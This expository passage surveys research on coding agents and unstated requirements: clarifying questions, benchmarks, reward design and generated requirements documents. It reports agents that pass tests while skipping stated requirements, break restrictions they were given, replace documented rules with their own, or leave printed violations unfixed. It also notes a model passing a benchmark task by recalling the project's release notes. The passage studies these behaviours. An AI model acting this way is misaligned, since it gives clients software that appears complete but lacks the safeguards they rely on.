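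On average, the ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 66.7%. Much of the drop comes from small failure rates compounding over a chain. At a 95% success rate, 20 requests in a row would all succeed about 36% of the time, and the agents got through 39% of chains without a failed request or broken test. The 51% is higher because it also includes chains in which the agent repaired the damage by the end.

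Errors also made later errors more likely. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 93.9% of requests when no earlier one was still failing, 89.4% when one was, 78.3% with two and 69.1% with three or more. Part of this decline is because hard requests tend to follow each other. To control for that, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests starting from the human developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 points lower. Agent-written code that had passed the tests was almost as good a base as human code.

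The agents could not supply the missing check themselves. When asked whether finished work was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Telling them only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%.

A wrong default could spread in the same way, though the study didn't test this. Suppose an agent's first version of the village clinic's system identifies each patient by phone number. Bookings, reminders and test results would all depend on that choice, and software tests that the agent wrote with the same assumption would keep passing. Somebody who knew that households share a phone would have to point out the error.

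## Whether the model asks about what is missing

A designer cannot infer whether the three doctors at a small practice want to open the records of each other's patients, so they ask the clinic. A language model can also ask, instead of building a default into the program. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides this ability into three skills: noticing that something is missing, asking a question that brings out the missing detail, and using the answer in the finished work.

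### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the client's time, so a designer shouldn't ask about everything. The standard rule for choosing comes from the theory of the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to language models. Let b be the model's belief about what the client wants, V(b) the expected benefit of the best action under that belief, and b_y the belief after hearing answer y. The value of question q is

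VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The model should pick the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, the model should stop asking and act.

When one answer would settle the matter, the rule is to ask if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the default is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the question. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the clinic's time. The default colour for the calendar is wrong with probability 0.8, but changing it later takes two minutes, so the expected loss is 1.6 minutes and the question isn't worth asking. A default that limits doctors to their own patients may be wrong with probability 0.3, and rebuilding the permissions would take ten hours. The expected loss is three hours, so the designer should ask. If the client might not know the answer, the left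 side also has to be multiplied by the chance that they do.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow much the same rule in conversation, asking when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information.

A model has to estimate p itself. If it hasn't identified the possibility that villagers might share a phone, its p is zero, and so is the expected loss, however large L is. The rule therefore only helps a model choose among possibilities it has already identified.

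### Whether models ask unprompted

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether coding agents notice missing information. They took 500 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects and had GPT-4o cut each one down to a vague summary. Human annotators had judged all 500 originals complete. When the prompt didn't mention asking questions, agents almost never asked any, even about the vague versions.

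The researchers then gave agents either version at random, with one of three instructions. The mildest said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, a firmer one told it to check that it had all the necessary information, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each model asked a question, first for vague requests and then for complete ones.

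| Model | May ask | Check first | Asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at telling the complete version from the summary. Llama asked questions about as often when nothing was missing as when something was, so its questions were not a response to gaps. Qwen 3 Coder, one of the strongest coding models in the group, never asked any. The summaries left out more than real users tend to, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

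Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In the newer test by Huang and colleagues, how often agents asked depended on what the request left out. They asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when the context was missing, and only 4.9% when the restrictions were missing, though they nearly always broke those restrictions.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the results of the same model and harness on the complete request. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. The few agents that asked about a request with missing restrictions would have succeeded 64.8% of the time. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the reply restores everything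 missing, whatever the agent asked. Even so, the main problem with missing restrictions was that agents rarely asked. These restrictions governed what the agent itself could touch, so the 4.9% rate of asking is only indirect evidence about access rules in software that an agent writes.

Ji and colleagues' results with vague maintenance instructions suggest why agents ask about some gaps and not others. Agents asked more often as the object of the instruction became less certain. As the intent became vaguer, the rate of asking for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. The same agent's rate rose from 42.0% to 47.1% when the wording moved the operation from a contained system to a shared or live one. Under the decision rule, the larger possible loss should have raised the rate by more.

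Ji and colleagues' explanation is that when an instruction leaves an object unnamed, the agent can ask a specific question. For example, it can see four old branches and ask which one the user means. Danger alone doesn't indicate that a fact is missing. The clinic's request is more like the dangerous instructions than the ones with an unnamed object, because "staff can look up patient records" reads as complete.

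Whether an agent asks also depends on the harness, the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it a dedicated tool for asking questions. Huang and colleagues found a similar spread. One harness averaged 26.6% across the incomplete requests, and the other three averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%.

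### Choosing the question

An agent that asks about everything is not much use either. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) points out that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. The benchmark withholds information that agents only discover they need partway through a task, and in its tests they rarely asked for help at the right time.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, the questions varied by model. Llama's were too general to elicit much information, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the code that the person reporting a bug often wouldn't know. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task, some of which the project's files could have answered. The Claude Sonnet models read the files first, then asked roughly four questions about how the program should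 behave, and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a separate model to write the questions, favouring those that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. That model matched GPT-5's success rate on vague programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

These experiments concern repairs to existing programs, where much of the answer is already in the code. Interviewing a client about a new website is closer to the clinic's case. In Jin and colleagues' interviews, the opening requests left out 632 details across the 101 websites. On each turn, up to a maximum of 20, the interviewing model could ask one question or end the interview. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 (the paper names both) played the client and never volunteered anything.

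DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered the most missing details, at 32%. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns and uncovered 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns and uncovered 8%. Letting the models reason before each question led them to ask useful questions earlier but didn't reliably uncover more details. With reasoning, DeepSeek's share fell to 19%, partly because it ended its interviews sooner.

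The kind of detail mattered more than the model's general ability. DeepSeek uncovered 48% of the details about interaction, such as how a search should work, and 46% of those about content, but only 1% of those about visual style. No other model did better on style. Style details were probably the easiest to obtain, since the simulated client would answer any relevant question and most people can say what colours they like. The models' only job was to interview, whereas a builder might sensibly skip such questions because a wrong colour is easy to fix.

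The study's only categories were interaction, content and style. None covers who may see or change what, so the study can't show whether a model would have asked about access. The opening requests also kept every main function of the site and left out only details. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the interviews easier than real ones.

### From answers to working software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether agents can question a client and then build what the client wanted. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of files. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client. It has the full requirements but reveals only what the agent asks about, and a supervising model checks every reply. The agent can ask any number of questions, but only before it starts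 building.

Two separate runs then start from this conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, which counts as delivered only if it passes every acceptance test. In the other, the same model answers questions about what the software should do. There are 512 questions across all the tasks, and a judging model gives each answer full, half or no credit. If one run did both, a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund could remind the agent of a rule it would otherwise have left out.

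| Model | Clarification score (%) | Tasks delivered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 | 57 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2 | 39 |

Models that understood more also delivered more, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine, although better models may be better at both. The gap between the two columns is partly due to the stricter standard for delivery, which requires the software to meet every requirement in a task. GPT-6 Astra's software met 88.5% of the individual requirements, and each task has about five. If its failures were independent, it would have delivered about 54% of tasks. It delivered 67%, so its failures tended to occur in the same tasks.

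The agents had instructions to clarify anything important to delivery, including how people would run the software and what its inputs and outputs should be. The scores therefore measure how well agents ask when told to, and don't show whether they would ask unprompted.

To measure what the conversation contributed, Li and colleagues reran two of the models on the same tasks, once with no client and once with the complete requirements in writing.

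| Model | Information | Tasks delivered (%) | Individual requirements met (%) | Clarification score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No client | 6 | 37.5 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Client answers questions | 49 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No client | 5 | 36.0 | 35.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Client answers questions | 39 | 77.8 | 73.2 |
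| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71 | 91.1 | 96.2 |

Without a client, both models had only the request, the files and what they could infer. They met more than a third of the individual requirements but delivered almost no complete tasks. Talking to the client raised GPT-5.6 Luna's delivery rate by 43 points, and having all the requirements in writing would have added another 26. The remaining quarter of its tasks failed even with the complete requirements, so missing information can't explain those failures.

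The conversation fell short of the written requirements largely because agents stopped asking questions too soon. Although they could ask any number of questions, by the end of a typical conversation the client had fully stated only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. These percentages understate what the agents understood, because they exclude partial answers and anything the agents worked out from the files.

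### Requirements that a model can explain but doesn't build

Each of the nine models failed to build some requirements in one run that it explained correctly in the other. These made up between 6.1% and 7.8% of the 512 requirements for every model. They account for a larger share of the requirements that stronger models failed to build, about two thirds for GPT-6 Astra compared with about one third for GPT-5.6 Luna. As models get better at learning what the client wants, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from not acting on it.

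In one task, the program had to return an empty result for an empty history and raise an error for a malformed one. GPT-5.6 Luna stated this rule correctly, but its program first converted any input to a list. This turned a malformed input (an empty dictionary) into a valid empty list, so the program returned an empty result instead of raising an error.

The gap resembles the one between answering questions about secure programming and writing secure code, because the model is prompted about each requirement only when it answers questions. The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In another task, GPT-5.6 Luna didn't mention what a filter should do when nothing matches, but its program handled that case correctly.

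An agent can also misunderstand an answer. Agents still wrongly explained between 2.8% and 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully stated.

The same two models did much worse when Li and colleagues let them keep asking questions while they built, even though a designer often discovers a gap only when it gets in the way. GPT-5.6 Luna's delivery rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Their clarification scores fell too. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. Stronger models might do better, but nobody has tested this.

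Asking early also fits the original Upwork jobs, where an average of 69.2% of the requirements that came up after the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation.

### Separating missing information from weak coding

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes of failure by varying how much the agent knows before it starts. They took 480 open-source programs in 12 languages and had a model write a detailed requirements document for each, based on the program's tested behaviour. They then rewrote each document as a vague request, cutting the average length from about 6,800 tokens to fewer than 300. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user answered only from prepared records of what the request had left out.

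Given the vague requests, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the test cases, the highest overall rate of the six models. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. No model produced more than 13 programs that passed every case. These figures aren't comparable with the delivery rates in SWE-Clar, because the programs are different and the overall rate gives credit for partly working software.

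GPT-5.5's questions uncovered 73.7% of the hidden constraints and Claude Opus 4.8's uncovered 69.6%, but Claude's programs passed slightly more tests. GPT-5.5 also left nearly a quarter of its questions unused.

On 50 of the smaller programs, Peng and colleagues compared five starting points: the vague request, two fuller versions of it, the vague request with every prepared answer attached, and the complete document. Attaching the answers removes any need to ask, yet four of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did worse with the attached answers than with the complete document. For those four, failing to ask was therefore not the whole problem.

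Peng and colleagues conclude that there are two gaps, one between the request and what an agent can find out, and another between what it has found out and a correct program. Part of the second gap may come from having to piece the requirements together, since the complete document is more coherent than separate answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 did no worse with separate answers, and more information at the start didn't always produce a better score.

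Vijayvargiya and colleagues found the same loss when models repaired existing code. When the models had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete requests, and Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, received the answer, and then searched the project for the file anyway.

### What the client doesn't say

All of these simulated clients have a written list of the requirements, so a good enough question always gets a good answer. This makes them easier to interview than a real client, who may be unable to state tacit knowledge such as the receptionist's free slot after lunch. Breaux and Singhal call such knowledge "unknown knowns".

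The tests also leave out requirements that nobody brought up. Li and colleagues took their requirements from conversations between clients and freelancers, including what the conversations implied, and Peng and colleagues took theirs from what existing programs do. If a client and a freelancer both overlooked an ownership check, and nothing they wrote implied one, an agent that also overlooked it would not lose points.

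Human interviewers have the same difficulty. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists the ways interviews go wrong, including failing to probe tacit assumptions and failing to identify people the software will affect. At the village clinic, the person commissioning the software is probably a manager, and the wife whose husband can read her test results isn't part of the conversation.

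An agent could finish by asking whether there is anything else it should know, but this would do little to help because clients rarely think to mention what seems obvious to them. Asking "Do any of your patients share a phone?" would get the answer at once, but only a designer who already knew that some households share phones, and had seen how this affects login codes, would think to ask it. Asking can settle whether a suspected requirement applies, but a model that doesn't suspect an access rule won't ask about one unless it follows a template that includes the question for every client.

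*From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that models left to chat freely often struggle to uncover implicit requirements and ask generic questions early on. It proposes guiding the questions with structured experience from earlier interviews, so that the model relies less on coming up with each topic itself.

Another approach is to let people describe their work. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* that people in interviews often describe their routines and difficulties without naming the software features that would help. Their tool combines these descriptions with information about the organisation's existing systems and infers requirements that nobody stated. They have tried it on twelve interviews about cybersecurity operations. A receptionist at the village clinic might say, "I ring the house and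 leave a message with whoever picks up." Nobody had to ask her whether the phone is shared, but the model still has to infer what that means for confidentiality.

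## What training and benchmarks reward

Even a capable model that can state the confidentiality rule may leave the ownership check out of its program. One explanation is that developers train models on tasks where they can leave the check out without penalty.

### Two programs with the same reward

The reward for a program usually comes from tests, as Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) likewise identifies functional correctness as the common basis of rewards for generating code from a written request.

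Suppose the clinic's request is a training task with three tests. Program A has an ownership check, while Program B checks only that the person has logged in.

| Action | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1: patient 1041 opens record 1041 | Shows it | Shows it |
| Test 2: a stranger opens record 1041 without logging in | Refuses | Refuses |
| Test 3: patient 1041 books a free slot | Books it | Books it |
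| No test: patient 1041 opens record 1042 | Refuses | Shows it |
| Reward | 1 | 1 |

In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several programs for the same task, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for program i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. If a third program crashes and earns 0, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Programs A and B then each have an advantage of +0.71, and the crashed program has −1.41. The model learns to avoid the crash, but training pushes it towards B as strongly as towards A. If the group contains only A and B, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them.

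Partial credit doesn't separate the two programs either. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the functional part of the reward is 0.6 for a program that runs and prints something, rising to 0.6 + 0.4k/T when it passes k of T tests. A and B would both get the full 1, so only a separate security score could distinguish them.

Adding the check can even lower the expected reward. If a model has probability e of writing the check incorrectly and blocking a legitimate user in one of the tests, programs with the check receive an average reward of 1 − e, while programs without it receive 1. Some test suites also fail programs that enforce a sensible rule nobody requested.

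### What passing the tests leaves open

Yao and colleagues, who built the TestJack auditing tool, describe this gap formally. A task has a text P, a fixed set of tests T and a reference solution G, which is usually the code that human developers wrote. The requirements of the task are

Q(P) = Qₑ(P) ∪ Qᵢ(P)

where Qₑ contains those the text states and Qᵢ those that follow from the text together with the documented behaviour of the existing code. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the task requires, and B(G) everything that the reference solution does. In a well-formed task, these sets are nested:

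B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

For the clinic, B(T) contains the first three rows of the table, and B(P) adds the refusal in the fourth. B(G) might also include listing the newest appointments first, which the developer happened to choose but nobody needs. A reward based on tests covers only B(T). Some training methods in the survey also reward similarity to the reference solution. This would favour an ownership check if the reference has one, but it might equally favour the reference's sorting order.

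TestJack looks for programs in the gap between B(T) and B(P). A model writes a new test for a requirement of the task, and the test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the audited program fails it. A second model then checks the test against the task text, without using the reference solution to decide what the task requires. Yao and colleagues ran this audit on five benchmarks, using attempts by Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models.

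| Benchmark | Attempts that passed | Of these, violated a requirement | Success rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7 → 25.8 |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7 → 52.9 |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4 → 16.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5 → 74.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4 → 36.4 |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6 → 33.2 |

About 80% of the violations come from DeepSWE, and without it the overall figure would be 18.6%. DeepSWE uses tests written from scratch to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from old projects, so careful test writing evidently doesn't prevent violations.

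Many of the violated requirements were stated explicitly. One task was to make a music server store the paths of album artwork, and the instructions required a new database column for them. The only graded test checked that a scan of the folders found the image files. GPT-5.6 Sol's program found the files and passed, but it never created the column, so it had nowhere to store the paths.

The 34.4% therefore doesn't measure how often models miss implicit requirements, because it includes stated requirements like the database column and leaves out many implicit ones by design. If more than half of the models with passing attempts usually skip an implicit requirement, Yao and colleagues treat it as a defect of the prompt and excuse the attempts that miss it. At least one such requirement appeared in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

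The rule is a reasonable way to judge a single model fairly, but it doesn't penalize omissions that models share. If the text didn't state the clinic's ownership check and most models left it out, TestJack would classify the check as ambiguous. TestJack also can't detect a missing safeguard if the reference solution lacks it, because the reference would fail the new test too.

### Why builders remove tests for unstated requirements

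A benchmark builder could keep tests for unstated requirements, but many such tests are unfair. SWE-bench, for example, takes its tasks from bug reports in open-source projects and its tests from the developers' fixes. In 2024, experts reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked functionality that the description never mentioned. One description covered a single fault in a number-theory function, but the tests covered all three faults that the original fix had repaired. Failing that task is weak evidence of a model's ability to infer requirements.

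Tests like these can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. By OpenAI's count, about 82 of the 500 tasks had flawed tests or descriptions. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports a top score of 97% in September 2026, or only 15 failures. Unless somebody has since repaired the tasks, the top-scoring model passed most of the flawed ones, and it is unlikely to have done so by inferring what the tests required.

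In *BACKENDFORGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests harder without adding hidden requirements. In each of the benchmark's 56 tasks, a model must build the server side of an application from a written specification and a list of the operations the server must offer. One AI agent proposed additional tests, and another kept only those that checked behaviour these two documents stated or necessarily implied. The second agent was not allowed to infer requirements from similar products, programming conventions or engineering taste. The review rejected 113 candidate tests, while 640 went into the benchmark.

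Their example of an unfair test checks what happens when a server is asked to delete something that doesn't exist. One server may return an error and another may report success because the thing is gone either way, and both are acceptable unless the specification says which response is required. But the same rule would reject a test for the clinic's ownership check if the specification said only that patients can view records. In Jackson and Zave's notation, the review keeps tests for requirements that S entails by itself and discards tests for those that also need K, so a benchmark built this way gives no credit for domain inference. If developers build training tasks by the same standard, those tasks won't reward models for domain inference either.

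Adding tests for the remaining requirements lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.4% to 28.6% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 58.9% to 17.9%. Authorization accounted for 29.8% of the added tests, compared with 14.4% of the original 7,250. The documents supported every added test, so the drop reflects rules that the models were given but didn't fully implement.

OpenAI used a somewhat different standard in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It counts a test as flawed if it enforces a requirement that the prompt omits and that a reader could not reasonably infer. Its reviewing agents could open the project's files, because nearby code and conventions often clarify a vague description. A hidden test for an unstated requirement can therefore be acceptable if the project contains evidence of that requirement. OpenAI also counts tests that check too little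 as flawed, and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken in some way.

### Minimal changes and direct answers

Instructions, like tests, may discourage a model from adding what a request omits. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise an implicit requirement but skip it because the harness often tells agents to make minimal changes. This instruction is useful because reviewers dislike edits that spread across a project. But to an agent asked to add a page of patient records, an audit log and a table of which clinicians treat which patients look like extra work to avoid. Yao and colleagues did not run the same tasks with and without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

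Training a model on human raters' preferences between two responses may similarly discourage it from asking questions. A rater who sees a finished program beside a clarifying question may well pick the program, because the harm from a wrong guess would appear only later in the conversation. Shaikh and colleagues found in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024) that training on preference data of that time made models produce fewer of the turns people use to check that they understand each other, including clarifying questions. The study supports the idea that preference data can discourage questions, but it examined conversation with older models and doesn't show how much such data explains why current coding agents rarely ask questions.

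At least one laboratory has stated aims that conflict with these incentives. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, in which it asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the user's deeper goals and implicit standards. In one example, a user who asks for a bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. In the clinic's case, Claude would at least need to tell the client that any patient can open any record. But a written aim affects behaviour only as far as training rewards it, and a test suite that runs the program does not score warnings in the accompanying message.

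### Whether the rewards cause the omissions

The audits show that tests omit behaviour that tasks require and that programs without this behaviour pass, but not that training on such tests makes models leave requirements out. Yao and colleagues offer the missing credit only as a possible reason, and the argument from the reward formula is not empirical evidence either.

Equal rewards for A and B explain why reinforcement learning fails to add the check, but they don't explain as well why it was missing in the first place, since they give the model no reason to drop a check that it already writes. Training could still entrench the omission, because if a model starts out writing programs like B nine times out of ten, about nine tenths of the upward adjustments go to programs like B.

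Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve rewards, is that a request about looking up records never makes the model consider confidentiality. Both explanations could be true, since rewarding the check might teach the model to consider it. Researchers could separate the two by training one model twice on the same tasks, with tests for unstated safeguards in only one of the runs, and comparing the results on new kinds of software. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The leading laboratories don't disclose all the tasks and rewards they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether some already include such tests.

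### Testing what a model could have found out

A test for an unstated requirement is fair if the model had a way to discover that requirement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark on this principle in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. They first examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself.

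In one example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a program that just retries will charge customers twice. The owner never says to charge each order only once, but it is fair to test for this because the agent can read the logs.

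The benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. AI agents converted fully specified tasks into this form, and human experts checked that the evidence in each project led to one required behaviour and that no file revealed it outright. The models attempted every task with the complete specification and again with the owner's partial request. With the partial request they could submit up to four times, and after each failure a simulated owner described what had gone wrong in use. The table gives the percentage of tasks where each model met all five requirements.

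| Model | Complete specification | Partial request, first submission | Partial request, by the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 |

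These models had instructions to treat the request as evidence and investigate the project, so the prompt did not cause the low scores in the middle column by requiring a literal reading. In a sample of 100 failures, 25 came from an agent replacing a documented rule with its own. In another 21, the agent ran a replay that printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it.

Ordinary users should not expect the same drop of 53 to 67 points, because the benchmark's builders designed every task around a gap, and in 39% of tasks the opening request covers none of the five requirements. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison. It also tests inference from a project's records more than inference from domain knowledge. A new clinic has no log of employees reading their neighbours' files, so its project might contain no evidence for the access rules.

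With the partial request, models earned 56% to 81% of their full-specification score on software tasks but 30% to 66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that a violated software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs something, while violating a research requirement, such as by omitting a control, makes nothing fail, so the agent has to read about the requirement. This difference fits the incentive argument, since models trained on execution might be expected to show it, but any model might show it because an error message is easier to notice than a sentence in a file. A missing ownership check is like a violated research requirement because it doesn't cause a crash.

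Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives models vague requests worded like messages between colleagues. An AI agent then follows recipes from experts to write tests that suit each submitted solution, so a program doesn't fail for having a different but valid design. The disadvantage is that different programs face different tests, whereas TiGanEval fixes its requirements before any model starts. In its announcement, Snorkel AI (2026) says the best models fail to meet its standard of senior-level correctness and taste more than 75% of the time.

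### Training models to infer or to ask

Liu and colleagues propose using their conversion method to produce training tasks as well, but they have not yet trained a model on them. Another way to reward unstated requirements is to have an expert list what a good answer needs. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trains a small Qwen model with such lists as the reward, on about 900 tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. Another model judges which criteria the answer meets. The lists can contain required items, bonuses and penalties, so an expert could reward an audit log that the prompt doesn't mention and penalise an unneeded requirement. The method would teach inference only to the extent that the criteria go beyond the prompt, because a list that merely repeats the prompt misses unstated requirements, as the clinic's three tests do.

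Rewarding questions directly has had mixed results. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents on conversations in which parts of the user's messages were masked, and added a bonus for moves that repair the gap, such as asking again. The bonus did not change success on new tasks. It made the signal differ from the ordinary task reward in only 2% to 7% of the groups of attempts, so it rarely affected the within-group comparison used in the GRPO formula. The trained agent was already asking in 76% of cases when an identifier was masked, but it lacked a sense of which task requirement was still open.

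The question-writing model in *Asking What Matters* learned more. Its developers first trained it on 3,000 examples of vague bug reports with suitable questions, then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports. Rewarding success on the programming task would have meant running a full coding agent for every set of questions, which was too expensive, so they scored the questions themselves:

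r = ¼ (r_new + r_diverse + r_answerable + r_relevant)

The first term is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer, and the second penalises stock questions that would fit any report. The third is the share that the user could answer. The last gives more weight to the kinds of information that had helped a coding agent most. Questions that fail an early stage get no credit from the later ones. The researchers then gave the answers to a separate coding agent working on 250 vague tasks.

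| Questions from | Tasks solved (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| Model trained on examples only | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| Full training without the answerability term | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| Full training without the relevance term | 32.0 | 2.2 |
| Full training | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning added 12.6 points beyond what the model had learned from examples, which is good evidence that a reward can improve questions. But the reward still judges usefulness by what somebody wrote down. Its relevance weights come from repairing bugs, so a question about an error message gets about three times the weight of one about how the program should behave. The training also treats a question as answerable only if the complete report contains the answer. If the village clinic's full requirements didn't mention phones, "Do any of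 your patients share a phone?" would count as unanswerable, and the model would learn not to ask it.

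## What generated requirements documents leave out

Before asking the model for a program, a clinic can ask it for a requirements document, so that somebody can notice a missing rule while adding it still takes only a sentence. In such a document, a *user story* states one need from one person's point of view, such as "As a patient, I want to cancel an appointment so that somebody else can have the slot". A *use case* sets out an interaction step by step, including what happens when a step fails. A *business rule* is a condition on what the system allows, such as how late a patient may cancel.

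### High marks from expert judges

Several studies have found that models write good requirements. In *Automated Non-Functional Requirements Generation in Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025), Almonte, Boominathan and Nascimento gave eight models 34 functional requirements (statements of what a system does) from specifications written between 2008 and 2011, and asked for the non-functional requirements that should accompany each one. The models produced 1,593. Ten software professionals with an average of 13 years' experience scored 174 of these for validity, meaning how coherent, relevant and well justified they were. The mean score was 4.63 out of 5, and about nine in ten requirements scored at least 4. Averages for individual models ranged from 3.96 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.94 for Llama 3.3 70B. However, each judge saw only one model's output, so a low average could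 be due to a strict judge.

*REQINONE* (Zhu, Cordeiro and Sun, 2025) describes an agent that turns meeting transcripts and other unstructured text into a structured specification. It summarises the text, extracts the requirements and sorts them by type. Three software engineering experts compared five specifications with the source text, without knowing what had produced each one. The agent's specification using GPT-4o scored 3.2 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.0 for one by an entry-level engineer. For internal consistency, the scores were 4.2 and 3.8. With three experts, the 0.2 gap in completeness is equivalent to less than a one-point change in one expert's score, and the experts saw only one document from each method.

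The engineer's document came from an earlier study, *Using LLMs in Software Requirements Specifications* (2024), which compared it section by section with documents by ChatGPT and CodeLlama, an open model. All the documents were about equally good on functional requirements. The engineer did best on design constraints and on the system's connections to other systems. The models did better on average on security requirements. CodeLlama's security requirements were detailed, but ChatGPT's were generic.

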